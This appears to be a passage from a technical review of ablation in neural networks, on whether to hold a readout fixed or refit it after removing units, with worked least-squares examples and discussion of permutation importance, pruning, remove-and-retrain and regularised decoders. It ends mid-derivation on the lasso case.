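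0.19 − σ²/n

With 100 fitting examples, this is negative only if the noise variance σ² exceeds about 19, far more than the variance of 3.8 that the two units contribute to the target. But if the units correlated at 0.99, the unique contribution would be 0.02, and a noise variance of 2 would be enough. Units with such close substitutes are common in large layers.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish a variable's true importance from its estimate. True importance compares the best possible predictors with and without the variable, so it can't be negative. The estimate can be negative because it also contains errors from the fitted models and the finite evaluation sample. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) explains that two functions must be estimated, one with the variable and one without. Experimenters should therefore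 often expect a slightly negative result when they refit after ablating a redundant unit, and this doesn't show that the unit does harm.

With the readout fixed, a negative result means instead that the unit makes the existing system worse, even if a better weight would make it useful. For example, if the units are uncorrelated and a unit's fitted weight is more than twice what it should be, mean ablation of that unit lowers the held-out error.

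Choosing the wrong baseline can also produce negative values. Suppose the trained readout is ŷ = 1 + x₁ + 0.5x₂, which gives unit 2 half its correct weight. Its mean squared error is σ² + 0.25. Removing unit 1 and refitting reduces the error to σ² + 0.19, so unit 1 seems to have an importance of −0.06. The error falls because refitting also corrects the weight of unit 2, which hides the loss from removing unit 1. Refitting the intact readout on the same data and by the same procedure restores the value of 0.19. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring the importance of variables, uses a definition in which the analyst fits the model twice, once with the variable and once without it.

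Using "the same procedure" for every refit needs some care. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen choose their models' settings once, with all variables present, and reuse them in every refit. This saves a lot of computation, but they acknowledge that settings chosen for the full model may not suit one with variables removed. Some procedures also select which variables to use, and *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that leaving one variable out can then change which of the others are selected. Penalties on the readout's weights raise both problems, and a later section deals with them.

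### Permuting a variable or leaving it out

Statisticians have also argued over whether to refit a prediction model when measuring the importance of its input variables. In 2001, Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests. The analyst shuffles one variable's values among the examples, runs the unchanged model on the shuffled data and records the loss of accuracy. Applying this to a unit is resample ablation with a fixed readout. The main alternative is leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), where a covariate is an input variable. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) defines it as the increase in prediction error from not having access to that variable, which requires fitting a second model without it.

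Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derived the increase in error with and without refitting for linear regression. In the notation above, permuting a variable in a fixed least-squares model raises the squared error by 2w²S on average. Dropping the variable and refitting raises it by w²S(1 − R²), apart from a small term from estimating the weights. The factor of 2 comes from the extra noise that resampling adds. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, note that removing a variable from a fixed model raises the error half as much as permuting it, which matches the values of 2 and 1 in the running example.

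Bladen and colleagues say that permutation measures "predictive sensitivity" and LOCO measures "model necessity". They link permutation to a regression's weights and LOCO to its t-statistics, the weights divided by their standard errors. In ordinary least squares, LOCO's link is exact on the fitting data. Removing a variable and refitting raises the sum of squared errors by w²S(1 − R²), which equals t² times the estimated noise variance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) makes the same distinction between "model reliance", which describes one given model, and "algorithm reliance", which compares models fitted with and without the variable.

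Hooker and Mentch argue that permutation gives correlated variables too much importance, while Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, argue that LOCO gives them too little. In a linear model, LOCO equals the squared weight times the variance that the other variables cannot predict, so it approaches zero as the correlation grows, even if the weight stays the same. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this "correlation bias" and propose a version of LOCO that measures how much the error would increase if the variable were dropped and had been independent of the others. In a linear model, that increase is the squared weight times the full variance. For unit 1 it is 1, so their corrected version of the refitted measure gives the same value as mean ablation with a fixed readout.

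"Bias" is a fair word only if the analyst wanted to measure the effect of ablation with the readout held fixed. If unit 2 can supply nearly everything that unit 1 supplies, a unique contribution close to zero is the right answer. The correction is also difficult, because estimating what would happen if two highly correlated variables were independent requires predictions for combinations that hardly occur in the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman found that without simplifying assumptions about the model, the estimates could be far off and the confidence intervals wide.

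### The extrapolation argument

For a least-squares model, permutation correctly measures each variable's importance to the model as it stands, however strongly the variables correlate. Hooker and Mentch's criticism concerns flexible models. They simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. Five variables had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When all ten variables were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the same order for linear models, random forests and small neural networks. They then gave two of the five equally weighted variables a correlation of 0.9. The linear models kept the correct order, but the forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three variables with the same weight, and often above a variable with a weight of 1.2.

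They attribute this to extrapolation. If two variables always rise and fall together, the training data contain no examples in which one is high and the other low, so training doesn't determine what a flexible model predicts for such examples. Shuffling one variable creates many of them. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

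They illustrated the effect with a target that depended only on x₁, and included an irrelevant variable, x₂, that had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Within the range of the data, the predictions of random forests depended little on x₂. Outside it, they depended on both variables, so shuffling x₂ made it look important. A hundred neural networks trained on the same kind of data instead made similar predictions where there were data but diverged where there were none.

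Refitting avoids the problem because the new model trains on data without the variable and makes predictions only for ordinary combinations of the rest. On the ten-variable task, the refitted measures gave the same order of variables for all three kinds of model and assigned less importance to the correlated pair. Hooker and Mentch also tested real data, training random forests to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables. Temperature looked important under Breiman's measure but quite unimportant when they shuffled it before training a new model. They warn that an analyst who selected variables using Breiman's measure might have kept temperature and left out the year.

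The argument also applies to lesions, but in fewer cases than it first seems. Setting x₁ to 4 while x₂ is 0 can't distort a measure of how much a linear readout relies on x₁, because changing x₁ has the same effect on a linear function whatever the value of x₂. The danger comes from nonlinear layers above the ablated unit, where the replacement may cause what Li and Janson call spoofing. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that extrapolation also does no damage if the model has learned to ignore the variable completely, because the model then uses only the remaining variables, and shuffling doesn't change their distribution. The forests in Hooker and Mentch's example don't meet this condition, since they ignored x₂ only where they had data.

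Instead of refitting, an analyst can keep the model and redraw the variable from values that are plausible given the others, a method that *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) calls conditional feature importance. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) builds on one version of this method, in which the analyst predicts the variable from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors among the examples, and adds them back to the predictions. In a test with two variables that correlated at 0.95, this still put some points outside the range of the data. Converting each variable to a bell-shaped distribution before the shuffle, and back afterwards, kept the points inside that range.

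For unit 1, the restricted shuffle increases the loss by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, compared with 2 for the free shuffle. Borgonovo and colleagues prove more generally that, for a perfect predictor under squared error, free permutation gives twice Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated measure, and restricted permutation gives twice the output variance that remains, on average, once all the other variables are known. So a restricted shuffle measures something close to a unit's unique contribution, even though the readout stays fixed. Stating whether the readout was fixed or refitted therefore doesn't fully describe a protocol, because a replacement that draws on the other units can have much of the effect of a refit. Restricted shuffling needs a good model of how each unit depends on the others, which may be hard to obtain for a layer with thousands of units.

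### The same choice in pruning

The same question arises in network pruning, where engineers have two competing formulas. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to delete the weights that matter least, and they defined a weight's saliency as the rise in training error from deleting it. Deleting every weight in turn to measure this would have taken too long, so they approximated the error near the trained solution with a quadratic function. The saliency of a weight u is then hu²/2, where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to u. This formula assumes that the other weights stay fixed.

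Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, replaced the formula with one that lets all the other weights readjust at once. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights. The saliency of weight q is w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq), and a second formula gives the new values of the remaining weights. The old and new saliencies are equal when H's off-diagonal entries are all zero, so that the best value of one weight doesn't depend on the others.

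Deleting the weight w₁ in the running example has the same effect as zeroing unit 1, so both formulas apply. Both are also exact here, because the mean squared error is quadratic in the readout's weights. The second derivative with respect to w₁ is twice the mean square of x₁, or 10, so Optimal Brain Damage gives a saliency of 10 × 1²/2 = 5, which matches the strictest row of the table above. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives 0.19 when the intercept can adjust along with the other remaining weights, which matches the refitted readout.

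Hassibi and Stork showed that the difference can change which weight looks least important. They trained a network with nine weights to compute exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two inputs is on) without error. Optimal Brain Damage, Optimal Brain Surgeon and a rule that deletes the smallest weight each deleted a different weight. After Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted its weight and readjusted the others, the network still made no errors. The networks pruned by the other two methods could not relearn the task even with further training. When Hassibi and Stork repeated the test from other starting weights, the other two methods sometimes deleted the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

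Le Cun and colleagues accounted for readjustment by deleting some weights, retraining the network and then computing new saliencies. They ranked weights by the predicted rise in error with the other weights held fixed, but judged the result by the error after retraining. In a digit-reading network with 2,578 adjustable parameters, the predicted rise in error was accurate for about the first 800 deletions. With retraining, the error stayed almost the same until about 1,500 parameters were gone. The ranking worked well enough there, though the exclusive-or network shows that it can fail. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues later argued that retraining a heavily pruned network may make it perform worse.

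### The network's readout and the analyst's decoder

Refitting a network's own last layer changes the system under study. New output weights might have recovered some of the accuracy that Meyes and colleagues' digit network lost without neuron 12, but they would also have made it a different classifier. The refitted network's accuracy would still help show what the remaining neurons encode, but not how the original network classifies digits.

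A decoder fitted by an analyst is a measuring instrument outside the network. Cho and colleagues, for example, could refit their number decoder without changing any weights in AlexNet. The usual objection to refitting is that it replaces the thing being studied. With this kind of decoder, that objection applies only if the decoder itself is the subject, as it was in their study.

For most other purposes, leaving an analyst's decoder fixed has a serious drawback, because decoders that work about equally well can rely on different units. Compare ŷ = x₁ + x₂ with ŷ = 0.2 + 1.9x₁. The second decoder's error is only 0.19 higher, which an analyst with few examples or a noisy target might not detect. Under mean ablation, the first decoder gives each unit an importance of 1, while the second gives unit 1 an importance of 1.9² = 3.61 and unit 2 an importance of 0, even though the network is the same.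 If the analyst refits a least-squares decoder both with and without the unit, each unit's importance is 0.19, whichever decoder the analyst started with.

This sensitivity to the particular weights is an advantage when the readout is the network's own, because a measure of reliance should reflect the weights the network actually uses.

### When to use each protocol

The case for a fixed readout is strongest when someone has to predict or explain the behaviour of a system already in use. de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, discuss a bank whose model refuses a loan because of the applicant's credit score, although income actually determines whether the applicant will repay. If the bank wants to tell the applicant how to get approved, it needs to know what its model uses. A refitted model might do just as well without the credit score, but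 that doesn't help someone whom the current model has turned down. Fixed-readout lesions also take little compute, since each needs only one more run over the test data, and they require no new training examples or choice of fitting procedure.

Refitting makes the most sense when the question is about the task or the layer rather than the particular weights. De Marchi and colleagues argue that only a full refit is guaranteed to reveal which variables the data require. Suppose a model reaches the lowest possible error but happens to use a variable it doesn't need. If no variable is a perfect function of the others, any replacement will sometimes differ from the true value, and the fixed model will then get worse. The unneeded variable therefore always appears important. A model refitted without it can reach the lowest error again, which correctly gives the variable an importance of zero. Their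 argument assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn the true relation. A linear readout may not be flexible enough to recover information that the other units hold in nonlinear form, so a unit's contribution is "unique" only for that kind of readout. Within that limit, the increase in error after refitting is the right guide for deciding whether to keep a unit in a layer that will get a new readout anyway. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend the corresponding measure for deciding whether to collect one more variable.

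Reporting the performance loss both before and after refitting the readout is more informative than reporting either alone. Readers who see only the loss of 1 before refitting may conclude that the layer would lose that information without unit 1, while those who see only the loss of 0.19 after refitting may conclude that the system hardly uses the unit. Together, the numbers show that the system relies on unit 1 and that unit 2 could replace 81 per cent of what it supplies.

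The comparison can also reveal a poorly fitted readout. With a least-squares readout, the increase in error after refitting can't exceed the increase without refitting on the fitting data, because the ratio of the two, 1 − R², is never greater than 1. If it does, the readout's weights are not the least-squares weights for those data. In the extreme case, the trained readout gives a useful unit a weight of zero.

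For a linear least-squares readout, a single fit is enough to calculate how much each lesion increases the error, both with the readout fixed and after refitting. The unit's weight and variance give the increase with the readout fixed, and the weight's t-statistic gives the increase after refitting. Other readouts need a new fit for every lesion, which takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of units. An experimenter can then lesion every unit with the readout fixed and refit for a smaller set, as long as this set isn't just the units with the largest fixed-readout increases. If the readout isn't optimal, choosing only those units would leave out the ones whose information the readout ignores.

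## What have studies that refit or retrain after ablation found?

Most published lesion studies follow only one protocol, so readers have to work out whether a result shows how much the network relies on the ablated units or what those units contribute that the others can't. The distinction matters a great deal for *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024), which refits the readout after lesioning, because the paper draws conclusions about what certain cells do in the brain.

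### Spatial units in object-recognition networks

Some neurons in and around the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular spot (place cells), faces a particular way (head-direction cells) or is near a wall (border cells). Many neuroscientists regard these cells as the basis of navigation. Luo and colleagues suspected that such cells appear in any sufficiently complex network that receives input from its surroundings, whether or not it navigates.

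Luo and colleagues built a virtual room in which a simulated animal could stand at 289 locations in a 17 × 17 grid and look in 24 directions. They ran the resulting 6,936 views through VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects, and through a second convolutional network and a vision transformer. They also tested all three networks with random weights. Linear decoders with an L2 (ridge) penalty then estimated the animal's location, heading and distance to the nearest wall from the activities of one layer. In the main tests, the researchers fitted the decoders on views from 30 per cent of the locations and tested them on the rest. For every network, trained or untrained, the decoders made much smaller errors than guessing at random or always naming the middle of the range.

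Many units met neuroscientists' criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and most of the tuned units responded to a mixture of properties, such as place and direction. Luo and colleagues ranked the units of each type by how strongly they showed the property, removed increasing shares of the top-ranked ones, and fitted new decoders to the remaining units each time. They tested the decoding of location after removing place units, heading after removing head-direction units, and distance to the wall after removing border units. Errors barely rose, even with a large proportion of the top-ranked units gone, and removing equally many random units had a similar effect.

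They then ranked the units by the size of their coefficients in the original decoders. Removing the units with the largest coefficients and refitting did raise the errors, and removing a larger share raised them further, although some decoding was still possible after a large share was removed. This second test shows that the procedure can detect damage. The result also roughly matches the refitting formula, in which the loss grows with the square of a unit's weight, though the ridge penalty affects which units get large weights.

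The results show that the most place-like units supply little information about location that a new decoder can't get from the rest of the layer, and the same goes for the other two types and their quantities. They don't show that a system already using those units could lose them without harm. In a layer where the other units predict each unit almost perfectly, ablation can harm a fixed readout many times more than a refitted one. Testing for that harm would have required keeping the original decoders, as Cho and colleagues did with their number decoder. Even then, the result would have applied only to a decoder added by an analyst, because VGG-16 doesn't use its activity to navigate a room. Removing one cell type at a time also left units of the other types in the layer, so the decoders always had some spatially tuned units available.

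### The reviewers' objection

The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews and a short assessment, which describes the findings as important and the evidence for the conclusion as incomplete. The third reviewer objected that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and doesn't measure spatial cognition. The reviewer wrote that to justify the claim that spatial cells play no privileged role, the authors would need to lesion the tuned units of a network that performs a task such as navigation and see whether it could still do the task. That would be a fixed-readout lesion of a system that uses spatial information.

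The reviewers also questioned the comparison with brains. The first pointed out that place cells and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, whereas the units in these networks depend entirely on what the simulated animal sees. The third noted that place units without a preferred direction were a small minority in the networks but are common in the hippocampus, and added that the case for place cells already rests on experiments that manipulate the cells as well as on recordings. The second found the methods consistent and the argument convincing, but thought that training on spatial errors might have turned the object classifier into a navigation network.

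Luo and colleagues replied that the reviewers had misread the purpose of the work. They said they were offering a null model, a simple system without spatial machinery against which researchers should test claims about special cell types, and did not intend it to reproduce every finding about the hippocampus. They told the second reviewer that decoding also worked with untrained networks and that linear readouts are standard in neuroscience.

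The null-model reply is a good answer to the complaint about realism. If units that look like place cells appear in a network with random weights, finding such units in a brain is weak evidence that they exist for navigation. But the reply doesn't justify the word "superfluousness" in the title, because a null model can't show that cells have no role in a system that does navigate. Luo and colleagues planned to blur the images to match rodent vision, vary the room, and test how the units respond when the room changes, but none of these is a navigation task. The version eLife posted on 28 August 2024 is marked "Not revised", so it contains none of the planned experiments.

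### Probing and ablating the same units

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared freshly trained probes with fixed-network lesions on the same groups of units in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each layer and image class, they measured every unit's selectivity (how much more it responded to that class than to others) and magnitude (its average activity over all images). They divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each group into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

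They then fitted a linear probe to each group alone and recorded how well it predicted the class. Separately, they set the group's activity to zero in the otherwise unchanged network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in the other networks.

The two measures agreed only in part. Probes did well on groups that responded strongly to the class, and also on groups that responded much more to other classes. Zeroing the second kind of group did not affect how well the network recognised the class. Zeroing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active did the most damage, often far more than zeroing neighbouring groups. In one layer of AlexNet, this pushed "bookcase" down the ranking by nearly 300 places on average. For the junco, a small bird, zeroing a group never pushed the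 class down by more than 60 places in any layer. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, the damage was spread over more groups.

A likely reason for the largest disagreement is that Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on images of the class in question. A unit that responds mainly to other classes is fairly quiet on those images, so setting it to zero changes little, but a probe can still use its low activity to tell the class from the others. The effect of magnitude may also come partly from the replacement value, because zero ablation removes a unit's average activity too, and the most active units have the highest averages. Repeating the lesions with each unit's activity replaced by its mean would show how much of the effect remains.

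A probe fitted only to a group of units measures what the group could supply by itself, which is also different from what refitting the readout without the group measures. In the two-unit example, the two units together explain 3.8 points of the target's variance, and a readout fitted to unit 1 alone explains 3.61 of them. Mean-ablating unit 1 gives a loss of 1 with the readout fixed and 0.19 after refitting. All three figures are correct, and a unit can score high when probed alone but low on both ablation measures.

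Two later studies found similar disagreements in other kinds of network. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activity of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They divided the activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activity vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and by how much the model used them. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10. Ablating features important to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs while its text stayed coherent, compared with 6 per cent for the same number of features important only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. Ablating the probe-only features disturbed the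 probe's output instead. So the probe and the model relied largely on different features.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects, and replaced the activity at image patches containing objects with activity from another image. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from these patches, but replacing their activity didn't change the answer, perhaps because it was too late for the information to reach the network's output. In the middle layers, replacing the activity did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. A linear readout refitted after a lesion may likewise miss information that later layers can use, and so underestimate how much the lesion removed.

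### Refitting only the readout of a lesioned network

Few studies seem to directly compare fixed and refitted readouts after the same lesion. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* does so in a recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself at each time step) with an extra pathway modelled on the cerebellum. The study disabled this pathway and measured performance before and after retraining only the readout. The two tasks were delayed matching, which requires comparing an input with an earlier one, and parity, which requires reporting whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even.

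Disabling the pathway greatly reduced accuracy in delayed matching, and training a new readout recovered part of the loss on the longer versions of the task. In parity, accuracy was close to chance at most lengths before and after retraining. According to the study, a mismatch between the lesioned network's activity and its old readout can't explain the whole loss. The lesion results without retraining couldn't have supported that conclusion.

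Unlike VGG-16, a recurrent network feeds the effects of a lesion back into the remaining units at every step. The new readout therefore receives activity that the intact network might never have produced. If performance doesn't recover, a linear readout can no longer extract the necessary information from the lesioned network. The disabled pathway didn't necessarily carry that information. It may have helped the other units compute it.

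*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses a similar design for pruning. It ranks the 4,096 neurons of a trained network by importance, keeps the smallest set that accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total importance, and retrains only the readout on all 500,000 training examples. Because the set of neurons stays fixed and retraining starts from the original readout for those neurons, any improvement during retraining comes from refitting rather than from a different choice of neurons.

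### Retraining a network without its face units

In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) let all the remaining weights change during retraining. They started with a VGG16 network that recognises both faces (1,714 people) and objects (423 categories). Their face units were the 20 per cent of filters in the last convolutional layer whose lesions most damaged face recognition, and they chose object units in the same way.

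With the network otherwise unchanged, ablating the face units reduced accuracy on faces from 92.54 to 30.45 per cent (a drop of 62.09 points, although the paper gives 59.80). Ablating the object units reduced accuracy on objects from 52.34 to 21.19 per cent. Miao and Dobs then retrained lesioned networks. In some, they ablated the units only at the start, so that the units could recover during training. In others, they kept the units ablated throughout.

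Retraining on faces restored face accuracy to its original level or higher under both conditions. When Miao and Dobs permanently ablated both groups of units and retrained on faces and objects, performance on both tasks recovered. Accuracy on a task ended below its original level only when they left that task out of retraining, as with objects when they retrained a network on faces alone. They concluded that the original specialised units are not strictly necessary.

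That conclusion is about what the network can learn, so it is compatible with the large drop before retraining. The trained network relied heavily on its face units, but a network of the same design could learn to recognise faces without them. At least three-fifths of the filters in the last convolutional layer were still available, and all the other layers could change too. Miao and Dobs compared the retrained networks with the original one, which had no extra training, so the slight improvements may come from longer training and not from the lesion.

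Miao and Dobs also asked whether the retrained networks used the same units as before. Where units had been ablated only at the start of retraining, they lesioned the same units again afterwards. Lesioning the object units did about as much damage as it had originally, so retraining had largely restored their old role. The face units regained more of their importance when retraining covered both tasks than when it covered faces alone. Where the face units had stayed ablated, lesioning the object units still damaged object recognition about as much as before, and Miao and Dobs inferred that face recognition had not moved into them. Measuring how much that lesion damaged face recognition would have tested this more directly. They acknowledge that they did not identify which units took over face recognition. It might now depend on a new set of specialised units or be spread over many units.

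### Removing pixels and training again

The best-known retraining test removes parts of the input instead of units. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) compares methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) The usual check was to replace the highest-scoring pixels and see how much the classifier's accuracy fell. The paper proposes remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which replaces those pixels with the mean colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images. The better the scoring method, the less accurate the new network should be.

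Hooker and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods and controls on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an ordinary network reached 76.68 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of pixels were removed, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. With retraining, three widely used scoring methods were no better than choosing pixels at random, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy scores did much better than random.

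Hooker and colleagues argue for retraining because images with most of their pixels replaced are unlike the images the network was trained on. Without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because the pixels held important information or because the network handles such unfamiliar images poorly. They also argue that the replacement colour is uninformative only to a network that has learned to treat it that way. Their argument about distribution shift is close to Hooker and Mentch's argument about extrapolation.

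The ImageNet figures support part of this argument. At most 13 of the 76 points lost without retraining can be due to information missing from the images, since a new network recovered the rest. The recovered points may reflect not only the strangeness of the images but also real reliance, meaning that the original network used the missing pixels and could not switch to others.

Hooker and colleagues' own toy example shows this. They generated data with 16 features:

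x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is whether z is positive. The vector a sets how strongly each of the 16 features depends on z, and it is non-zero for only four of them, so only those four contain any information about the label. Every feature also contains shared noise η, scaled by d, and a little separate noise ε. When features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones, the accuracy of a least-squares model fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it stayed the same until all 12 were gone.

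Hooker and colleagues take the early fall as a failure of testing without retraining. Yet the least-squares solution for these data gives the uninformative features non-zero weights, because they help to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the informative features. Setting the uninformative features to their mean of zero leaves that noise in the output, so the fitted model does rely on them. A model retrained without them does not need them, because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. Distribution shift plays no part, because the model is linear. The results differ because testing without retraining measures which features the fitted model relies on, while retraining measures which information the task requires.

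### When distribution shift is the problem

Good evidence shows that the shift matters for photographs and convolutional networks. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on them. Its answers drifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which look more like the pattern of black squares than like the rest of the picture. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first.

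Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches missing greatly reduced the problem. Vision transformers treat an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of painting them black. Without retraining, the transformer often kept its original prediction or chose a related class, and retraining made little difference to how often its predictions changed.

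Distribution shift is therefore a reason to retrain only when there is no better way to remove the part. With hidden units, an experimenter can first try a different replacement value. For example, when Parodi and colleagues replaced a transformer's registers with their means instead of zeros, almost all of the damage disappeared without any retraining.

### Is the retrained model the right model?

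Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose pixel scores they are testing. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible when the original network is good at its task, but it isn't guaranteed, because a fall after retraining shows that the images have lost information, which the original network may never have used.

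Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, build a counterexample from this gap. Each input consists of two independent coin flips, and the label is the first flip. One scoring method gives the higher score to whichever flip the model is said to use. When that is the second flip, ROAR removes it, but the new network can still predict the label from the first, so ROAR rates the method poorly. Another method always gives the first flip the higher score, whatever the model. ROAR then removes the only information about the label and gives this method the best possible rating, although its scores contain no information about the model.

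Song and colleagues found a similar effect in real images. Blurring a map of pixel scores can't add information about the network, since the blurring uses only the map. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, although some of the differences were small. This is probably because blurred maps remove connected regions, so neighbouring pixels can no longer make up for the missing ones. In photographs of birds, training after removing a random 50 per cent of pixels gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 per cent after removing a single random rectangle of the same area, though neither choice used any knowledge of the network. Song and colleagues still see a use for ROAR, but they advise against ranking methods by its scores alone and recommend reporting how blurred the maps are.

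They also mention an earlier criticism by Rong and colleagues, that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class to the retrained network. For instance, a bird-shaped region filled with the mean colour may still be recognisable as a bird. This can't happen in the unit lesions described above, because they remove the same units for every input. But the problem with neighbouring pixels does have a counterpart in unit lesions, because removing units that can substitute for one another will do more damage after refitting than removing the same number scattered across the layer.

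### Irrelevant or redundant?

If accuracy doesn't fall after retraining, the removed part may have been useless, or other parts may have contained the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and propose removing more and more of the input. If accuracy holds steady and then drops sharply, the features removed just before the drop were probably the last of a redundant set. However, where the drop occurs depends on the order of removal, and if many redundant sets overlap, there may be no sharp drop.

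Luo and colleagues' flat error curves are ambiguous in the same way. Spatially tuned units could contain little information about position, or a lot that the other units also have. Fitting a decoder to the removed units alone would help distinguish these possibilities. If it located the animal well, the units would contain position information that the remaining units can replace.

Adding a fixed lesion can sometimes settle the question. A large loss that disappears after refitting suggests that the unit was in use but replaceable, provided that the damage didn't come from the replacement value. But a fixed lesion can also have almost no effect when a network spreads information over many units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports such a case in a language model with a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating the unit's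 output changed the next-word prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount that would have made the unit look irrelevant if this had been the only experiment. The study attributes the small effect to redundancy, partly because ablating whole blocks together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

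## How does a regularised readout change which units look important?

The formulas for how much a lesion increases squared error, w²S with the weights fixed and w²S(1 − R²) after refitting, assume a readout fitted by plain least squares. Analysts usually add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, as Luo and colleagues did with their spatial decoders. When several units carry the same information, the penalty determines how the readout divides the weight among them, and therefore which of them look important when lesioned.

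### Why analysts penalise the weights

Layers often have more units than the analyst has examples. *Representation with a capital ‘R’* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle) predicted a brain area's response from 4,096 units, using 1,000 training images. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) searched 348,160 neurons of a language model, using at most 2,000 questions at a time. When units outnumber examples, infinitely many sets of weights usually fit the training examples perfectly, and most of them predict new examples badly.

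When units are correlated, the readout weights can be poorly determined even with plenty of examples. Suppose two units are identical, their shared activity x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is 2x. Any two weights that add up to 2 predict the target perfectly, whether they are 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 102 and −100. Ablating unit 1 with the readout fixed raises the mean squared error by 1 in the first case, 4 in the second and 10,404 in the third. (Zero and mean ablation are the same here because the mean is zero.) If the units are very similar but not identical, one pair of weights fits best, but a slightly different set of training examples can change those weights a lot.

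### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Write MSE for the mean squared error on the training examples and wⱼ for the weight of unit j. The three common penalties give these objectives, which the analyst minimises:

- Ridge, or L2: MSE + λ Σ wⱼ²
- Lasso, or L1: MSE + λ Σ |wⱼ|
- Elastic net: MSE + λ₁ Σ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σ wⱼ²

The analyst chooses the penalty strength λ and usually leaves the intercept out of the penalty. For a decoder that assigns classes, a classification loss replaces the squared error. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) writes out all three penalties in that form. Software packages scale the loss and the penalty differently, so a reported λ is hard to interpret without the formula.

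Ridge penalises the square of each weight, so two weights of 1 add a penalty of 2λ, while a single weight of 2 adds 4λ. Ridge therefore spreads weight over similar units. It shrinks weights towards zero but rarely makes them exactly zero. Lasso penalises the absolute value of each weight, so two weights of 1 add the same penalty as a single weight of 2. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which is why analysts use it to pick out a small set of units. Elastic net combines the two penalties, so a sparse solution can still include groups of correlated units.

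### Two identical units under each penalty

For the identical units and λ = 0.1, the ridge objective is

(2 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.1(w₁² + w₂²)

At the minimum, both weights are 8/8.4, or 0.952. The intact readout has an error of 0.009, because the penalty keeps the sum of the weights below 2. If we ablate one unit and keep the readout fixed, the error rises by about 1.09. If we refit with the same penalty, the remaining unit gets a weight of 2/1.1, or 1.818, and the error rises by about 0.02.

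The lasso objective, for weights that are not negative, is

(2 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.1(w₁ + w₂)

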